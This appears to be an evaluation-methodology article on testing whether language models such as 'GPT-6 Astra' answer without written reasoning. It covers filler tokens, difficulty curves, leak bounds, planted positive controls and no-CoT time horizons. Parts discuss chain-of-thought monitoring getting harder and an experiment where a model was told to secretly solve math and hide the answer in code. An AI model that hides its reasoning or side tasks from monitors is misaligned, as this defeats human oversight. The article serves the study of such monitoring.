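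Pachocki gives a different explanation in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He writes that improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, are making OpenAI's models much smarter even without written reasoning. He had earlier said that chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming harder for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture. Raschka thinks that Astra likely uses looping but that better training methods and data probably did more for its performance.

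Pachocki is in a much better position to know than anyone outside OpenAI, but his essay includes no measurements that separate the two causes. They may overlap, because a looped design could be one reason pretraining improved. The ten-step lookups don't distinguish between them either, since a better-trained model of the same depth might also have learned to do them. OpenAI could test this by training a looped and an unlooped model on the same data with the same computing budget, then comparing their direct answers. If Astra can run with different numbers of loops, testing it on one set of problems while varying that number would take less computing.

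The number of loops matters to an evaluator whichever explanation is right. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Greenblatt's worry that Astra's depth might be a "dial" that OpenAI has set low but could easily turn up. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether such a setting exists. If it does, raising it could improve direct-answer scores without adding any tokens to the usage record.

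In some looped designs, filler tokens could add depth as well as width. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (2026) points out that if loops share their stored values, an early loop at one token may read what a late loop produced at the token before, without the model writing it down. A long chain of reasoning could then continue across filler, and a limit on depth per token would no longer limit the depth of the whole run. There is no public evidence that Astra works this way. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing stored values between loops and found that it made their model worse.

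### What to fix and report

The plain score, with one copy of the problem and no added filler, should come first because it is the easiest to compare across studies. Scores with extra text need a more exact description than "with filler":

- The full filler string, its position and its length in the model's own tokens. Greenblatt's "300" is the number that the count reaches, and some tokenizers use two tokens for each number.
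- The number of copies of the problem, and whether the worked examples contain the same repeats or filler.
- Who wrote the extra tokens. If the model wrote any, the evaluator should report how often it produced the required string and how the scorer treated the other runs.
- The compliance rate for each version of the prompt, since filler can change how often a model reasons or abandons the format.
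- The number of loops, if the developer discloses it or the evaluator can set it. Otherwise, the exact model version and the test date at least make a later change easier to spot.

The evaluator should also choose the filler before looking at the final results. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds, and the best of 17 will look good partly by luck. To avoid this, the evaluator can pick the kind and length on half the problems and report the score on the other half. The evaluator should also test repeating the problem if the claim is about the most a model can do without writing steps, because GPT-5.2's arithmetic score would have seemed stuck at about 26% without repeats.

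## Whether the scores look like direct answering

An evaluator can also check the no-reasoning condition from the pattern of scores. Written steps help most on long problems, so a model that is answering directly should become less accurate as problems need more steps, and it should fail most tasks that need a long series of dependent operations. Its scores should also be similar under different ways of enforcing the condition. These checks can't prove that any single run involved no reasoning, but unlike a zero in the usage record, they don't depend on the provider's count.

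### How accuracy should fall

Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time when it works internally and 99.5% of the time when it writes the step down. It would score 81% without writing and 99% with writing on two-step problems, and 35% and 95% on ten-step problems. A real model also has a limited number of layers, so its direct answers should become little better than guesses once problems have enough steps.

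GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on Subramani's airport question fell from 100% to 20% as the question identified the city less directly. But an extra step doesn't always lower the score. Subramani also asked for a famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to brew sake. A longer version identified the grain by a country's national drink, and the country by its flag. Astra got both versions right in all 20 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0% and 5%. The facts in that chain are very well known, and Subramani thinks Astra's limit is about four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare. A difficulty curve is therefore useful only if its questions get hard enough that the model starts to fail.

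### Greenblatt's difficulty check

Greenblatt used a difficulty curve to choose the competition problems for *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each problem from 1 (easy grade-school work) to 10 (harder than any AIME problem). It also estimated how many minutes a typical AIME qualifier would need to solve each one.

The ratings had no relation to Opus 4.5's 80–90% accuracy on the older public sets, so Greenblatt concluded that it had memorized answers. On the new set, accuracy declined smoothly as the ratings and estimated times rose. The decline appeared within each of the MATHCOUNTS, Hungarian and Harvard–MIT groups, and problems of similar difficulty had similar solve rates whichever contest they came from. The Harvard–MIT tournament took place after the model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorized those answers, but there are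 only about 40 of these problems.

Having a model rate the difficulty of problems it will later answer is a bit circular. If Opus 4.5 rates a problem as easy because it has memorized the answer, accuracy will fall as rated difficulty rises, even on a contaminated set. This is less worrying because Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5's ratings didn't predict accuracy on the older sets, and that on the new set they also predicted the accuracy of a different model, Claude Opus 4.

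### What else can flatten the curve

Hidden reasoning could also produce a flat curve. With 12,000 reasoning tokens, Opus 4.5 solved 97.6% of the new problems rated 3 or lower and 90.6% of the whole set. If it had used hidden reasoning on the older sets, its scores might well have looked the way they did.

In Greenblatt's case, the results on the new problem set largely rule out hidden reasoning. Opus 4.5 scored only 45.2% on that set when answering directly, and a model that secretly reasoned on every problem should have scored about 90% there as well. It would be a strange coincidence if hidden reasoning affected only the AMC and AIME problems.

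A third possible cause is that the model finds all the problems easy. Astra scored 100% on a set of 500 arithmetic problems, so its results on that set cannot show a decline. An evaluator can separate the three causes by changing the problems.

| Cause of a flat curve | Accuracy after changing the numbers | Response time on harder problems | Accuracy on much longer problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized answers | Falls | Stays about the same | Falls, unless the model memorized those too |
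| Hidden reasoning | Stays about the same | Rises | Stays high for longer |
| Problems too easy | Stays about the same | Stays about the same | Falls |

New numbers must not change the method or difficulty of the problem. Changing 14 boxes of 23 pens to 17 boxes of 26 is fine, but changing them to 10 boxes of 20 makes the problem easier and could hide a drop in score.

A smooth decline in scores as problems get harder can rule out a complete failure of the no-reasoning condition, but it can't rule out reasoning in a few percent of runs, which would hardly change the curve. Suppose a model answers 80% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones correctly without reasoning, and would get 98% and 85% with it. If it reasons in a tenth of all runs, its scores rise to about 82% and 26.5%, which is still a steep, ordinary decline. To score 70% on the hard problems, it would have to reason on about 77%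 of them.

### Tasks that should defeat a direct answer

A control task has to be easy for the model when it can write out its reasoning and too hard when it can't. The ceiling on opaque serial depth, which Sheffield and colleagues turned into a working measure, gives reason to expect that such tasks exist for any standard model. But the ceiling doesn't show which tasks qualify, because a task that looks serial may have a shortcut.

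Astra's perfect accuracy on chains of ten lookups is compatible with both direct answering and hidden reasoning. The score would be suspicious if each lookup had to wait for the one before, but the model could first work out where every entry leads after two lookups, then combine those results to get four, and then eight. Ten lookups would take about four rounds of this, and a hundred wouldn't take many more. A long sum that repeatedly divides and rounds down is harder to shorten, because each rounding depends on the exact value before it.

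Choosing control tasks by measuring how many tokens a model uses to solve them is safer than choosing them by how serial they look. OpenAI did this when it tested whether Astra could secretly solve math problems during coding work. It selected problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 output tokens, to be fairly sure the model needed written reasoning to solve them. An evaluator could use the same filter and then run the problems under the no-reasoning condition, where nearly all the answers should be wrong.

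### Do Astra's failures on puzzles rule out secret reasoning?

Astra did badly on several tasks in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. It scored 31% on 534 sudoku questions, 15% on 219 questions about KenKen (a number puzzle in which arithmetic clues restrict each group of cells) and 20% on 1,500 questions involving hash functions, which scramble their input through a fixed series of operations. The evaluators use the low puzzle scores to argue that Astra would fail longer tasks. Those scores could also be evidence that Astra wasn't reasoning in secret, by the same logic that Subramani applied to the hardest multi-hop questions.

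This argument also gives an upper bound on the share of runs that leaked. If a share *q* of runs leaked, and reasoning gives the right answer a share *s* of the time, leaks alone would produce an accuracy of *q* × *s*. So *q* can't be more than the observed accuracy divided by *s*. If Astra always solves KenKen when it reasons, at most about 15% of the KenKen runs leaked, or about 20% after allowing for sampling error.

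A leak of that size can't account for most of Astra's 77% on competition math. If 15% of the math runs had leaked and all of those answers were correct, the direct accuracy on the other runs would be (77 − 15)/85, or about 73%. Even if Astra solves only half of the KenKen questions when it reasons, which would raise the bound on leaks to 30%, accuracy on the other math runs would still be about 67%.

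This needs two assumptions that the evaluators didn't test. One is that Astra can solve the puzzles with reasoning. They probably aren't hard for it, but the post doesn't report its scores with reasoning, and if *s* is very low the bound is useless.

The bigger problem is that leaks may affect tasks differently. A sudoku can take hundreds or thousands of tokens to work through, while a short competition problem may need only a couple of dozen. If Astra sometimes used 20 hidden reasoning tokens, its math score could rise while its sudoku score hardly moved. The sudoku failures are therefore good evidence against long hidden reasoning on the puzzles, but much weaker evidence against short hidden reasoning on math. To test for short hidden reasoning, the control should be a math task that takes about 20 written tokens to solve and that the model seldom gets right when answering directly.

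The contrast between the tasks is still informative. Astra solved most of a set of competition problems that take strong students minutes each, but failed puzzles that people finish faster. Subramani noticed the same thing and estimates that someone who knew the relevant facts would need less than two minutes to answer the multi-hop questions Astra misses. A model reasoning freely should do better on the quick puzzles, whereas success at direct answering depends on how much of the work the model can do in parallel.

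### Planting reasoning on purpose

Every check so far could miss leaks without the evaluator knowing. A positive control tests for this. The evaluator deliberately allows reasoning on some runs, mixes them with the ordinary ones and sees whether the checks flag the runs with reasoning.

Suppose an evaluator is testing 900 problems. A script picks 120 extra runs at random and lifts the condition for them. In half of these, the model may think as long as it likes. In the other half, it may write one short line of working, because long reasoning is easy to catch and a control with nothing else would make the checks look better than they are. The script then cuts each planted reply down to its final number and hides the labels from whoever runs the checks. (To test a search of the text itself, it should leave the working in.)

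If the checks catch all 60 of the short leaks, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5% on the miss rate. If they catch only 45, they miss a quarter, and an evaluator who finds 12 leaks among the ordinary runs should estimate that there were about 16. If they catch none, finding no leaks in the ordinary runs is no evidence that there were none.

The score checks need their own positive control. On Greenblatt's set, replacing 5% of Opus 4.5's direct runs with reasoning runs would raise its score by about 2 points, which is within the margin of error. Replacing 20% would raise it by 9 points, which would be obvious to anyone who knew the score without the reasoning runs.

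Comparing scores on the same problems with and without reasoning is also a basic test of the problem set. If the score hardly changes when the model may reason, either reasoning is leaking into the direct runs or the problems are no use for detecting leaks. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) runs 80 competition problems with reasoning disabled, at high effort, and in a third condition that makes the model reason through a tool. Astra doesn't allow reasoning to be disabled, so the experiment uses its lowest effort level instead. Its "off" runs may therefore contain some reasoning, and an evaluator would have to check for this before using them as a clean baseline.

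OpenAI's side-task experiment comes close to a positive control for detecting reasoning by reading the text. OpenAI told Astra to solve a math problem while it worked on code and to hide the answer in the code. A monitor that saw the whole run and looked for irrelevant math detected this every time. GPT-5.6 Sol usually solved some of the problems when they were the main task but nearly always failed them as side tasks. The result is reassuring for problems that need at least 1,000 tokens, but OpenAI's monitor could read the hidden reasoning, and outside evaluators can't.

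### Comparing enforcement methods

Two methods that both keep a model from reasoning should give similar scores on the same problems. An evaluator might switch thinking off in one run, use a recall prompt in another and allow a single output token in a third. A method that scores well above the rest is worth auditing, though it may just suit the model best.

Scores should be compared problem by problem, because a model tends to get the same problems right each time. In Greenblatt's filler result, the score rose from 45.2% to 51.0% on 907 problems. If the two runs are treated as separate samples, that rise is about 2.5 standard errors, and chance would produce a difference that large a bit more than 1% of the time. Pairing the answers by problem reduced that probability to about 4 in 10 million.

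Suppose a model gets 60 problems right with a recall prompt that it gets wrong in the one-token run, and 25 right in the one-token run that it gets wrong with the recall prompt. The net difference is 35 problems, with a standard error of √85, or about 9, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The evaluator can then examine those 60 problems. If most are long and the responses to them were slow, a leak is likely. If they are a mixture of easy and hard problems, the model may have lost marks for format because of the one-token limit.

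Agreement between the methods' scores is weaker evidence of direct answering when the methods could fail in the same way. If a relay drops the reasoning from every response, a recall prompt and a low effort setting may allow the same amount of hidden reasoning and produce matching scores. At least one method should rule out reasoning by design, for example by prefilling the answer label on an open-weight model and limiting the output to one token.

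### The no-CoT time horizon

A time horizon turns the difficulty curve into a single number. For a no-CoT horizon, the evaluator records whether the model gets each problem right without written steps and how long a person takes to solve it, then fits an S-shaped logistic curve:

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*).

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how steeply accuracy falls. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half. If *b* is close to zero, the curve is nearly flat and a tiny change in the data can move *h* by hours.

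In Greenblatt's data, Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of roughly 3 to 4 minutes. It solved almost exactly half of the problems in that range when the prompt contained five copies of each problem. For the models that benefited from repeats, repeating the problem lengthened the horizon by about 0.4 doublings, or a factor of 1.3.

The minutes are Opus 4.5's own estimates, and Greenblatt doesn't trust them below half a minute. If they are all half as long as they should be, the true horizon is twice as long, but the curve has the same slope and is just as useful for spotting leaks. Random errors are worse because they mix easy problems in with hard ones and flatten the curve.

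A horizon also depends on the kind of task. In its cybersecurity tests, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) limits its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to tasks similar to those in its own set. It also warns that some of its human times are expert estimates that could be too high or too low.

### Why Astra's horizon is so uncertain

Some of the tests were too easy for Astra. It scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 task sets in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, including arithmetic and chains of lookups. After correcting the scores for guessing, the evaluators fitted the curve to the 31 sets with short answers and got a horizon of 2.5 hours. They didn't believe this estimate because few of the tasks were that long, which left the fit poorly constrained.

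They then added ten hypothetical task sets, with human times from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score 0% on all of them. The horizon fell to 18.7 minutes. The published slopes, 0.276 for the first fit and 0.554 for the second, give these predicted success rates:

| Human time | Fit to the 31 real sets | Fit with ten hypothetical sets added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 80% | 84% |
| 10 minutes | 68% | 59% |
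| 2 hours | 52% | 26% |
| 96 hours | 27% | 4% |

The first curve is hard to believe at the bottom of the table, where it implies that Astra could solve more than a quarter of four-day problems without writing anything down. The second curve is more plausible there, but only because the evaluators put the zeros in by hand.

The result depends heavily on the number of added zeros. These estimates are medians from repeatedly resampling the data, and they differ somewhat from the single best fits above.

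| Hypothetical sets added | Horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| One, at 32 hours | 1.6 hours | 11 minutes to 219 hours |
| Three, at 4, 8 and 16 hours | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |
| Ten, from 2 to 96 hours | 22.8 minutes | 8.2 minutes to 1 hour |

The evaluators estimate a rough range of 8 minutes to 1 hour, and think 15 to 40 minutes is most likely. Removing the saturated sets gave 9.2 minutes, but that figure is probably too low because it excludes the tasks on which Astra did best.

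In the comments on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a reader objects that the range for the time horizon comes from assuming Astra would fail every task longer than two hours. The reader wouldn't be surprised by a 60% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, and would conclude only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes. One of the evaluators replies that the original fit isn't informative either, and that Astra already does badly on some short tasks.

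The reader has the stronger argument here. The data support the lower end of the interval, which stays between 8 and 13 minutes in all four rows of the table. The upper end is mostly an assumption, and it ranges from one hour to infinity. Zero is a reasonable guess for a 96-hour task, but the low scores on sudoku and KenKen are weak evidence about a two-hour task of another kind.

The 80% horizon, the task length in human time at which Astra succeeds four times out of five, is much steadier. It rose only from 1 minute to 1.5 minutes when the evaluators added the ten sets, because many of the real tasks are that short. That makes it a measurement, unlike the 2.5-hour figure.

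A single horizon also hides how much Astra's performance varies between task sets. Sixteen of the 37 sets gave usable horizons, ranging from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for a task of monitoring another model's actions. The median was 2 or 3 minutes.

### The 30-minute estimate for math

The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30.9 minutes for Astra covers only competition math, so it doesn't mix unrelated tasks. OpenAI's system card, the primary source, doesn't list the problems, explain where the human times came from or describe how the institute stopped Astra from reasoning. It mentions that the institute had limited time for testing.

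The other evaluators' results on Greenblatt's competition problems are the closest comparison. Their best fit for Astra was 15.2 minutes, while resampling gave a middle estimate of 24.3 minutes with an interval of 17.1 to 41.2. It's odd that the best fit falls below the interval. The resampling allows for errors in the human times, which flatten the curve, and this may have raised the estimates. The institute's 30.9 minutes is within the interval but about twice the best fit.

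The two results agree well enough to make a gross error in either one less likely. They would be stronger evidence against leakage if it were clear that the institute had used a different method to prevent reasoning. Memorized answers could also have raised both results. Subramani suspected this on first seeing the 30-minute figure and wrote new multi-hop questions to test it. Astra's success on them removed most of the doubt about its general ability to answer without written steps, but the questions weren't math, so some of the 30.9 minutes could still come from memory. New competition problems, written after Astra's training ended and timed on real students, would provide better evidence than another fit to the old ones. Evaluators will also need longer problems if later models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, do better.
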